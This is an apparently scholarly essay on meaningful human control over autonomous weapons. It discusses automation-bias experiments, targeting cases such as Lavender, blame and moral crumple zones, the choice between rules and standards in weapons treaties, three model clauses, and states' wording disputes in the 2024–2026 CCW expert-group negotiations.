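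The cadets were also better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. The comparison group identified 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but they can't say whether training caused it.

The most encouraging result is that the cadets took account of how much testing the adviser had been through. They changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when it had been tested extensively and 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. The comparison group changed 11.7 and 11.4 per cent, respectively. So the cadets' deference depended partly on whether they had reason to defer, which is quite unlike pressing a button by reflex.

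A moral judgement is harder to check than a physical fact such as the shape of a wing. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked with an adviser for three months, 41 with a robot and 21 with a human. They then faced an imaginary war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers. Sacrificing the soldiers would kill 6 million people, and sacrificing the civilians would kill 4 million.

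When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The share was almost the same whether the adviser was a robot (20 of 41) or a human (10 of 21). The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again, 16 of them back to their original answer. Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. The median shift was also modest, at one step along the five options.

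These experiments suggest that people defer to machines partially, and to varying degrees. They don't show whether an operator's review starts to have value at a particular level of control or gains it gradually, because none of the researchers varied control in small steps. In the two aircraft studies, the harder rounds changed several things at once. A better test would give operators some wrong recommendations, vary the review time from two seconds to two minutes, and measure whether the share of mistakes they catch jumps at some point or rises steadily.

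### Twenty seconds for each target

In 2024, press reports described strikes in Gaza being approved in roughly twenty seconds each. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) still treats these reports as fact. By this account, the Israeli system Lavender produced tens of thousands of potential human targets in the first phase of the war. Operators often spent only twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike, despite a reported error rate of 10 per cent, and frequently did little more than rubber-stamp them.

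Kahn and colleagues disagree. Relying on a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, they think the early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

The twenty seconds is therefore not an established example of empty involvement. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important human decision came earlier, when commanders decided how sure the army had to be. Whether careful or reckless, that decision wasn't empty, because it affected every name on the list.

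Suppose the reports were right, and there were 30,000 targets, 3,000 of them mistaken. If operators caught only one mistake in twenty, the reviews would keep 150 people from being attacked by mistake, even though each review would be almost worthless by itself. Defenders of the degree view can fairly ask how something that spares 150 people could be morally empty. But improving the reviews would have taken little extra time. At two minutes each instead of twenty seconds, they would have taken 1,000 hours in total, which is one working week for 25 people.

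Armies have since become faster. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an American corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. The system analyses images and other data to help identify targets. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. This shortens the preparation for a decision and needn't shorten the decision itself. But American forces also attacked thousands of targets in a short period, so the time for considering each one may well have shrunk too.

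### Taking the blame

When a strike goes wrong, people look for whoever approved it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the nearest human can be blamed for an accident they had only limited control over. This person serves as a "moral crumple zone", protecting the technology's reputation as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Blaming the wrong person in this way is a different problem from the responsibility gap, in which there is nobody to blame for a death.

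Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A stuck valve was letting cooling water drain away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had ignored problems with the filters and the designers had not given the operators the reading they needed.

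The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had more time than the operator in C, but the information they got was just as unhelpful. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up, which stalled the aircraft. Recovery required lowering the nose, but the angle had become so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, which made the correct action seem wrong. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

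Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while showing technicians that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could have learned of the overdoses only from patients who complained of pain. Investigators also had months to trace the fault to the software before the accidents became public, and the blame fell on the manufacturer.

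This comparison suggests that people with a little control are most at risk of unfair blame. The technicians had so little that nobody could plausibly accuse them, while someone with full control deserves the blame. The safety driver in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is an example of someone in between. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's set-up disabled the car's own automatic braking, but the driver had looked down and could perhaps have braked. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

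The operator in C is in much the same position. An investigator would find a record of the operator pressing "approve", but might find no similar record of the officer deciding to allow only five seconds or the engineers deciding to reduce the evidence to a label.

### Whether an empty role is worse than none

If a person's part adds nothing, and that person may take the blame for what others did, it may be better to have nobody there. The presence of an operator can also make other people less careful. Suppose engineers keep testing a weapon until only 2 per cent of its strikes are wrong if they know nobody will check it, but stop at 5 per cent if they expect an operator to catch mistakes. An operator who catches one mistake in ten brings the rate down only to 4.5 per cent, so more people die than with no operator. The operator would have to catch 60 per cent of the mistakes to make up for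 the engineers' lower standard.

A person with power but poor information can also do harm directly. The operators at Three Mile Island made things worse by switching off pumps that the automatic system had rightly switched on. The operator in C is less dangerous in this respect, because a refusal can only leave a radar standing, though people may die if that radar is guiding missiles towards a city.

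So an operator's presence can be worse than useless. The engineers' example has a break-even point that resembles a threshold only because a steadily increasing benefit has to outweigh the harm from less careful testing. If the engineers tested the weapon as though nobody were going to check it, the break-even point would disappear, because the operator's small chance of catching a mistake could only help. Similarly, unfair blame depends on how others describe the operator's role. An army could avoid much of it by recording who set the time limit, who chose the display and who accepted the error rate, along with who pressed the button.

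### Empty for one purpose and useful for another

Whether a role is empty depends on its purpose. In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) argues that people can control military AI in various ways, and that workable policy needs a careful taxonomy of them. If we sort them by purpose, the approval in C has a different value in each row.

| Purpose of human control | What the approval in C adds |
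|---|---|
| Preventing wrongful strikes | Very little, unless the label itself gives away a mistake |
| Having someone to answer for the strike | A named person, who can answer for little more than pressing a button |
| Having a human decide to kill | A decision, but hardly a considered one |
| Keeping the public's trust | Reassurance, as long as people don't know about the five seconds |

The purposes also require people at different points in the process. To prevent mistakes, an army should put people wherever tests show that they catch the most. If it wants someone to answer for the strikes, it could name an officer who approves the weapon's use beforehand and doesn't monitor the strikes. But if each death requires a human decision, a person must be involved shortly before the strike, even when this doesn't change the number of mistakes.

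A role that does nothing to protect civilians can therefore still matter for accountability. Suppose the operator in C complains in writing, three times, that five seconds is too little time. After a wrongful strike, investigators can use the complaints to show that the commander knew of the danger, which helps hold the right person responsible for the deaths. An automatic log could have recorded the approvals, but it would hardly have included such objections.

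Accountability of this kind requires investigators who look beyond the operator. If they stop at the last person to press a button, the role gives them someone to blame but not much accountability. Public trust is an even weaker reason to keep an operator in C. Reassuring the public does less to justify the role the more that reassurance depends on people not knowing what the operator does.

### Deciding beforehand

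A person can be present at the moment of attack and contribute nothing. Wood argues that being absent doesn't make a person's part empty, and distinguishes will-extending systems, which carry out what a person has decided, from will-offloading systems, with which the person defers to the machine and stops deciding.

Wood's main example is a weapon that recognises tanks by radar, engine noise and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from farms and building sites, or release it at night when the farmers are at home. Nobody can stop it after release, but the commander has decided what it may attack, where and when. Wood compares a commander whose weapon destroys a bulldozer anyway to a soldier who throws a grenade at enemies in a building, knowing that civilians might be inside. The soldier controls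 the grenade, though not every consequence of throwing it.

Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. For Wood, meaningful control depends on the policy loop. People who approve recommendations one after another are in the firing loop, but may have no part in setting the rules. They also see the machine's recommendation before they have thought for themselves, which influences whatever they think afterwards. Wood calls people who merely defer to the machine "meat-robots pressing buttons".

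On Wood's account, variant B could involve meaningful control and variant C none, if the commander in B understands the munition and has chosen the area and time with care. The five-level scale, by contrast, ranks C above B because a human approves every strike in C.

Wood is right that a person's part in an attack can matter morally even if they are absent when it happens, because good planning can protect civilians. But this doesn't show how much control the planner has. Wood requires users to know a weapon well enough to foresee what it will do, says responsible use requires narrow limits on space and time, and rules out weapons that learn during a mission. A search of 500 square kilometres over six hours, based on general intelligence, meets these conditions poorly. Wood also writes that people control a weapon more tightly the more they constrain what it can do, so a person's will can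 extend through a weapon to a greater or lesser degree.

People can offload their will in the policy loop too. Planning software might propose a search area, a time limit and a list of targets, and a tired commander might accept all three with one click. Releasing the munition would then be as reflexive as any approval in C and would cover many more strikes.

But following a machine can be a considered policy. If a commander has tested the labels thoroughly in the same kind of terrain and then orders operators to follow them unless something looks odd, the operators' approvals carry out the commander's decision. Wood accepts that not every advisory system is will-offloading and that design and training matter. The behavior of the West Point cadets is consistent with this, since they deferred more to better-tested advisers.

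Wood also seems to apply different standards to the two kinds of user. According to Wood, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over it but uses that control negligently and criminally. Wood therefore judges control of the gun by what the person could have done. An operator who approves strikes by reflex, despite having enough information and time to judge them, could also have done better, so by the same standard this operator has meaningful control and is negligent. The operator in C has a better excuse, because five seconds and a label would leave even a conscientious person with almost nothing to judge.

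## How a weapons rule can state a line, a scale or a list

If five seconds and a label leave even a conscientious operator with almost nothing to judge, a treaty could forbid armies to work that way. It could set what lawyers call a rule, such as requiring at least sixty seconds for each strike. Or it could set what they call a standard, such as requiring enough time to judge the strike, and let a court decide later how much was enough.

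### Rules and standards

In *Rules versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers who write a rule decide in advance what people may do, so a court only has to find the facts. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because the court also has to decide what speed was excessive.

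Kaplow argues that lawmakers have to work out a rule only once, whereas drivers and courts have to work out what a standard means in each case. Suppose finding a good speed limit takes 1,000 hours of research, and each case takes two extra hours without one. The rule then saves time overall after 500 cases. A standard takes less work if cases are rare or very different from each other.

Armies carry out thousands of strikes, which is a reason to use rules. But an attack on a lone warship is so different from an attack on a house in a town that a single numerical threshold may suit neither.

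The choice between a rule and a standard is separate from the choice between a threshold and a scale. "Excessive speed" is a standard, but it divides drivers into two groups. A law that fines drivers ten euros for each kilometre per hour above the limit is a rule, but the fine rises by degrees. A government can therefore vote for a fixed number even if it thinks human control is a matter of degree, or for a vague phrase even if it thinks control is a threshold.

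The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott (2000) gives a courtroom version of the sorites paradox in *Vagueness in Law*. A British statute applies to raves whose music is loud enough to be likely to cause "serious distress" to people living nearby. Endicott imagines a million organisers on trial, each of whom played the music imperceptibly more quietly than the one before. The music ranges from deafening to inaudible. Somewhere in the series, the court will treat two consecutive organisers differently, although nobody could hear a difference between their music.

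Endicott accepts that the law does not settle some of these cases and that judges must decide them anyway, but he does not think this makes vague laws defective. He argues that a precise law can be more arbitrary. A law that fixed how many minutes parents may leave a child alone would punish some careful parents and spare some careless ones. A fixed review time for strikes would have the same fault, since some strikes take much longer to judge than others.

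### Numbers in weapons treaties

States have put numbers into weapons treaties since 1868, when Russia invited other governments to St Petersburg to ban a bullet that its own army had developed. The bullet exploded on contact even with a soft target such as a human body. The governments renounced any projectile under 400 grams that is explosive or carries a fulminating or inflammable substance. The rule is based on a standard in the treaty's preamble, that weapons should not uselessly aggravate the suffering of disabled men. A 410-gram shell does no less harm than a 390-gram one, but anyone can check whether a shell is under the limit by weighing it.

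The 1868 St Petersburg Declaration's 400-gram minimum for explosive projectiles became outdated when armies began shooting at aircraft and wanted small explosive shells. A typical 20-millimetre shell weighs only about 100 grams, and states have used such ammunition widely since the First World War. The Red Cross's study of customary law now describes a narrower ban, on the anti-personnel use of bullets that explode within the human body.

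The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) uses a list. It bans munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, but Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition that has all of these characteristics:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
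- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

A munition must meet every condition on this list, and doing well on one doesn't make up for failing another. A munition with ten submunitions doesn't qualify, however reliably they destroy themselves. The German SMArt 155, a sensor-fused artillery shell of the kind in Article 36's 2013 memo, carries two submunitions and qualifies. The American CBU-105 bomb works on a similar principle but releases forty, so the treaty bans it for the states that have joined.

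The third condition favours weapons that find their own targets. The negotiators wanted to avoid unexploded submunitions and indiscriminate effects over a wide area, and a submunition that picks out one vehicle helps limit those effects. But none of the five conditions concerns what the person firing the shell knows about that vehicle.

Amended Protocol II (1996), part of the United Nations convention under which the talks on autonomous weapons take place, limits how often certain mines may fail to disable themselves. These are anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance, and those that soldiers lay outside marked areas. No more than 10 per cent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

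Such a limit is exact but hard to check. To be 95 per cent confident that a type of mine meets the second figure, a laboratory would have to test about 3,000 of them and find none that still worked.

### "Excessive" and "feasible"

The best-known standard in this field is the proportionality rule, which is a "rule" only in the everyday sense. Under Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), attackers must compare expected civilian harm with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", but the article gives no ratio at which the harm becomes "excessive". In the Galić case (2003), judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected.

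Armies sometimes turn this standard into numbers for their own use. The *New York Times* reported in 2003 that American commanders in Iraq needed the defense secretary's approval for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The number determined who made the decision, but commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and the secretary approved them all.

When a court supplies a number afterwards, it can be rejected on appeal. In 2011, the same tribunal convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina after the trial judges found that forces under his command had shelled towns unlawfully. The judges had assumed that a shell landing within 200 metres of a military target was aimed at it, and used shells that landed further away as evidence of unlawful attacks. The appeals judges rejected the 200-metre standard in 2012 because the trial judges hadn't explained where it came from. A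 majority then held that nobody had proved the shelling unlawful, and acquitted Gotovina.

The law on precautions is closer to a scale. Article 57 of the same protocol requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Amended Protocol II defines feasible precautions as those "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including military ones. An attack that stays within the limit on excessive civilian harm can therefore still break the law if the attacker could easily have caused less.

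### Crootof's interpretive floor

Supporters of a control requirement can point to these standards when critics complain that "meaningful" is vague. The legal scholar Crootof (2016) argues in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* that the vagueness helps states agree. States accepted that everyone has a right to life despite disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. They could likewise agree to require "meaningful human control" even if one state read it as human approval of every action a weapon takes, another as the ability to veto, and a third as good programming. States would then settle the details through practice, such as reviews of new weapons.

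Crootof compares this with the existing bans on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and on weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Both bans settle the extreme cases but leave room for honest disagreement about the cases in between.

In Crootof's example of such a disagreement, campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines were already illegal because they were inherently indiscriminate, and the United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not. The standard didn't resolve this, so states had to negotiate the 1996 limits on failure rates, and many went on to ban anti-personnel mines altogether in 1997.

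Crootof would rule out any interpretation of a control requirement that undermines distinction, proportionality or precautions, and calls these three an interpretive floor. The floor is a minimum of protection for people in war, which is separate from any level of control below which control is worthless.

The worry is about strict definitions like that of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which requires full awareness of the target area and a means of quickly stopping the attack. Suppose a commander can use either a precision-guided munition, which doesn't meet this definition, or a crewed bomber, which does. The munition puts no crew in danger, and it may also kill fewer civilians because its accuracy lets it use less explosive. A strict definition would still push the commander towards the bomber.

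The commander could technically obey both laws, because the duty of precautions only requires a choice among lawful weapons and the commander can always choose not to attack. But the control requirement could still lead to more deaths, and Crootof rejects any definition that prioritizes control "at the cost of increased risk to soldiers and civilians".

That claim is much stronger than saying new law shouldn't weaken old law. Asaro, who rejects automated killing however well the machine performs, would reply that it doesn't allow a human decision to matter in itself. A more modest version seems easier to accept: when a control clause has two plausible readings, courts should choose the one that protects civilians better.

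Crootof doubts that any such requirement would close the responsibility gap. A trained operator may make an informed decision to use a well-tested weapon, which then does something unexpected and kills civilians. Nobody has acted wilfully, so nobody can be convicted under international criminal law. Crootof would instead make states liable for "war torts", so that victims get compensation without a criminal conviction.

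### A phrase that has not become a test

The case for vagueness depends on states eventually making the phrase more precise. Masoud Zamani argues in *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (Lieber Institute, 2025) that the phrase has yet to become a clear and enforceable standard. Even Article 36's 2013 paper used it in two ways, first as a requirement for individual attacks and then as a test of which weapons Britain should not develop.

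By 2024, states had told the UN Secretary-General that they thought human control should include sufficient information, limits on targets, area and duration, and the ability to change a system's mission or switch it off. Zamani objects that this list mixes legal aims with technical features and takes too little account of differences between weapons. A munition may not be able to return after launch, while a system that plans whole operations could replace a human staff. It isn't obvious what an off switch should do in either case.

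Zamani thinks the requirement works better as a standard for states designing and reviewing weapons than as a test on the battlefield. Applying it at those stages would catch some problems early, but a lawyer reviewing the radar-hunting munition before its purchase can't know whether a commander will later give it 5 square kilometres to search or 500.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". Its Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. "Levels" implies a scale, and "appropriate" is a standard that leaves the required level open. As Zamani notes, the United States holds that no "fixed,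 one-size-fits-all level" suits every context. The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, compares the American formula with those of Britain and NATO, which also rely on the word "appropriate".

The duty concerns a weapon's design, so an army could buy a weapon that allows careful judgement and then use it in a hurry. The directive covers use in a separate paragraph, which requires "appropriate care" and compliance with the law of war.

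Other parts of the directive are more exact. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. Some weapons are exempt from these approvals, such as supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects. A weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions. The directive leaves it to the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

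These thresholds concern how well the weapon works, so they don't set a minimum for human judgement. Officials can also waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need, according to Breaking Defense.

In the radar case, B would probably need both approvals because the munition chooses among emitters. C would be exempt if the munition can strike only what the operator has approved. The duty to allow appropriate judgement would still apply to C, but the senior officials who give those approvals would not have to consider whether five seconds is appropriate.

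The directive's wording quoted here dates from January 2023 and may change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) called for tighter definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

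A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask about safeguards against a revision that "curtails the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgement". A defense official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". If "in the loop" means that a human approves each strike, the 2023 text doesn't require it, since it provides for weapons that select and engage targets themselves.

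NOTUS also reports that the Senate's defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not say what this judgement would involve.

### Three model clauses

The following clauses show how drafters can use a line, a scale and a list. Each clause would apply to weapons that select or propose their own targets, including all three variants of the radar case, but not to defences against incoming missiles, rockets or shells.

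1. **Line:** No party may carry out a strike unless a person has had at least 60 seconds to review that particular target.
2. **Scale:** Everyone who plans, orders or carries out an attack must keep as much human control over it as the circumstances allow.
3. **List:** No party may carry out a strike unless one person (a) can stop it until two minutes before impact, (b) has enough information about the target and its surroundings to judge whether the strike is lawful, and (c) has the authority to refuse and must answer for the decision.

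The conditions in clause 3 correspond to the causal, epistemic and normative components of control. Condition (a) includes the two minutes so that the clause doesn't ban every weapon that nobody can recall in the last moments of its flight.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Allowed if the operator spent a minute on the radar before release | Prohibited, because nobody reviews the particular radar | Prohibited with five seconds, allowed with sixty |
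| Clause 2 | Allowed unless the army could have kept more control | Depends on whether a smaller area, a shorter search or a better link was possible | Depends on whether more time or information was possible |
| Clause 3 | Allowed | Prohibited, because the link is unreliable and the operator knows too little | Prohibited, because the operator knows too little |

Clause 2 can even reverse the ranking, because it requires whatever is possible and sets no minimum. In A, the army may have had a drone with a camera nearby and not used it. In C, the radar may be guiding missiles towards a city, leaving no time for anything better than a label. A would then break clause 2 and C would comply, although A involves much more control.

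Clause 1 gives armies the most certainty. An officer can check before an operation whether the schedule leaves sixty seconds for each target, though lawyers might still argue about what counts as a review. Under clause 2, the officer has to guess which alternatives a court will later consider possible. Clause 3 is in between, because its two minutes are exact but "enough information" leaves open the same question as Horowitz and Scharre's definition.

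An exact number is also easy to get around. The army in C could show the same label for sixty seconds, giving the operator no more information. It could also show forty targets at once for a minute, which leaves a second and a half for each. On paper, clause 3 prevents both tricks, because it requires that the operator have enough information to judge each strike.

Evading clause 2 takes more planning. An army could buy munitions without a radio link, so that its commanders could truthfully say that recalling them was impossible. Drafters could partly prevent this by extending the duty to the people who design and buy weapons, as the American directive does with its own standard.

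All three clauses are harder to enforce than the limits on mines and cluster munitions. An investigator can weigh an unexploded submunition found in a field but can't tell from a crater how long anybody looked at a screen. The attacking army has the records, and it may have reasons to lose or alter them. Even an unaltered log is enough to check only clause 1. For clause 2, investigators must also find out what else the army could have done. Clause 3 requires more facts than clause 1, but investigators can prove a breach by showing that one condition was missing, and in C a recording of the screen would be enough to show that.

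Technology would make the sixty-second requirement out of date. Better displays might let an operator understand in ten seconds what used to take a minute, and the clause would then delay strikes needlessly. Clause 2 adapts without being rewritten, since an army that acquires better links and cameras has to use them. But it can also come to require less control, because faster enemy weapons leave less time for it. Annual reviews like the one the White House ordered can keep a national policy up to date, whereas updating a treaty usually takes new negotiations. It therefore seems better to state the purpose in a treaty's main text and put any numbers in an annex that the parties regularly revise.

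Clause 1 gives an army no reason to allow more than sixty seconds, and clause 3 gives it no reason to improve any condition it already meets. Clause 2 requires more control whenever more is possible. But it may discourage armies from investing in control, because commanders must use a camera drone if they have one but are excused if their army never bought one.

States could combine clauses 2 and 3. An attack would have to meet every condition on the list, and the army would also have to keep as much control above that minimum as circumstances allowed. This is the legal counterpart of a floor, and it resembles how proportionality and precautions already work together. B and C would remain prohibited however urgent the attack. A would meet the minimum, but its commander would still have to send the camera drone if it was available.

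Someone who holds the degree view could accept this combination too. They would see the list as a way to stop armies from using "circumstances" as an excuse, without believing that control that falls short of the list is worthless. The two sides could still disagree about emergencies. If a munition like C's were the only way to stop missiles from hitting a city, someone who values control only for the lives it saves would want an exception, while someone who thinks every killing requires a considered human decision might refuse one.

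## The wording states negotiated from 2024 to 2026

Governments faced the same choice between lines, scales and lists when they negotiated in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). States could therefore agree on wording before deciding whether it would be binding. The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it until the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

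### From a ban to a need

An early draft from July 2024 would probably have covered variant C of the radar case, because its description of autonomous weapons included those that require "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36 (2024) supported this clause as a safeguard against loopholes. An operator who has five seconds and a label gives little more than nominal input, so the clause was close to a rule about morally empty involvement. By December 2025 the draft no longer included the clause and described only systems that work "without intervention by a human operator". That leaves out C, because its operator intervenes before every strike.

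The text of 8 November 2024 contained a prohibition on systems that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. It also obliged states to ensure such control. Article 36's *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* describes this combination as a "two-tier structure of positive obligation and prohibition on control". The prohibition sets a threshold, since a weapon operates either with such control or without it.

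The term "context-appropriate" allows the required level of control to vary, but it doesn't specify what would justify a change. It could permit less control only if that still achieves the same purpose in the new context, as in Amoroso and Tamburrini's policy. It could also permit a government that is losing a war to accept less control because it needs the weapon.

In 2025 the chair asked states whether human control had to be direct. Human Rights Watch (2025) continued to call for meaningful human control and treated "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a related concept.

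The text of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), no longer prohibits a weapon for lacking human control. It states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure compliance with international law, and that states "should" ensure it through measures such as the following five:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations
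- limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention
- timely deactivation, a self-destruct mechanism or something similar
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects

This makes control a means to lawful attacks. Under the 2024 wording, an army that used a weapon without human control would have broken the rule even if every strike was lawful. Under the 2025 wording, it can argue that it achieved the purpose of control because its strikes were lawful. The change is a large loss for someone who agrees with Asaro that killing requires a considered human decision, but a much smaller one for someone who wants control only to prevent unlawful strikes.

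The December text kept three prohibitions on use. One covers weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause superfluous injury or otherwise can't comply with IHL, and another covers attacks on civilians. The third, which bears most directly on human control, covers weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". Anticipating effects belongs to the epistemic component and limiting them to the causal one. A commander needs both, so neither can replace the other.

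Several phrases in the text look firmer than they are.

| Wording | Line or degree | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "cannot be anticipated and limited" | Line | How accurately the commander must anticipate the effects |
| "is needed" | Line, if it means that some control is always necessary | How much control |
| "adequately anticipated and controlled" | Line on a scale | Where "adequately" begins |
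| "in a timely manner" | Line on a scale | Seconds or hours |
| "a defined perimeter" | Line | The size of the perimeter |
| "as much as possible", about preventing automation bias | Degree | Any minimum |

Variant B does well on the five measures. Its munition searches for one type of target, for six hours, within 500 square kilometres, and the draft sets no maximum for any of these. The link is unreliable, but a munition that destroys itself after six hours still meets the fourth measure, because the draft joins deactivation and self-destruction with "and/or". Self-destruction after six hours would not protect refugees who arrive in the fifth hour. Variant B is more likely to violate the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit, since a commander with only general intelligence may be unable to anticipate what the munition will hit.

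In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 took that view. Observers at an online consultation in January 2026 still wanted the concept of control strengthened, according to Acheson (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

### The order of the words

The central phrase was "human control and judgement" in November 2024 and became "human judgement and control" in 2025. At the last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair proposed "control and human judgement". By then the sentence no longer included "context-appropriate", and a separate paragraph covered context.

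In September 2025, Pakistan had defined judgement as answering questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. It defined control as the ability to act on the answers, for instance by starting, stopping or redirecting an attack. The Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21) reports these definitions in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). Under them, control corresponds to the causal component, and judgement to most of the epistemic and normative ones.

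An automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026) records the dispute. Israel supported the new word order because it thought the old phrase, read as a single concept, strongly suggested ongoing human control over the weapon. It argued that people can exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits and the planning of the mission. The United Kingdom argued that human control is only one of the controls an army needs, some of which apply to the equipment.

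Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. It also wanted judgement to come first, since people must judge what the law requires before they can put it into effect. Norway called even the old phrase a major concession, but would consider the new one if the surrounding paragraphs kept the substance of human control. China wanted human control at the core of the provision and regarded judgement as part of it.

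The new order probably mattered less than these reactions suggest, because the chair's next sentence made clear that human beings exercise the control, directly or indirectly. Greece accepted the change for this reason. The order would matter much more in a later text that kept the phrase without that sentence.

### Deciding once or being able to act later

States also disagreed about what people must do when their control is indirect. The chair's proposal allowed indirect control only if people determined, from the attack's anticipated effects, that using the weapon would comply with IHL.

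Norway feared that this made one decision before activation sufficient. That may be enough for some attacks, but Article 57 of Additional Protocol I also requires constant care to spare civilians, so commanders may have to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Pakistan objected more generally that if the determination satisfies the rule, it can replace control. A commander who decides carefully and in good faith would have complied, whatever the weapon is then capable of. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act.

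Both preferred an Irish proposal, under which people must also retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to imply constant human control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy and was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Finland pointed out that every weapon reaches a stage after which nobody can abort the attack, and wanted to delete the reference to the whole operation.

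Norway replied to Singapore that the Irish wording requires people to still be able to apply a judgement to the weapon whenever the law calls for one, not to control it constantly. This seems a good answer, because a missile defence system that fires within seconds may leave no time in which the law could require a new judgement, whereas a six-hour search leaves plenty. In variant B, a careful commander could satisfy the chair's wording before launch but would fail Norway's test if refugees arrived after launch and the link was down.

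Finland added that an autonomous weapon can itself abort an attack at a late stage. This is true only if the weapon can recognise the reason to abort. The munition in B detects only radar signals, so a different munition would be needed.

Israel, by contrast, wanted a weaker requirement than the chair did. It proposed removing the requirement that humans make a determination, since this could imply a decision about each use, and requiring only that the weapon's use comply with IHL. That would leave little of the normative component in the sentence, because the use could comply without anyone having considered the particular attack.

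### Five measures or a menu

States also disagreed about whether armies had to carry out all the measures. In the United Nations transcript, Canada understood the measures as neither existing legal obligations nor cumulative requirements, so each state could choose those that suited its circumstances. Israel likewise regarded them as practical tools to use where appropriate. Finland called the list a non-exhaustive set of examples.

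The Red Cross replied that all the measures are necessary for autonomous weapons, even if their details vary. It emphasised that they set no specific thresholds, such as a maximum number of square kilometres or hours for a search. Some require only that users be able to do something, not that they do it. The Red Cross therefore considered the measures to be a minimum already, and thought they would become meaningless if states made them optional.

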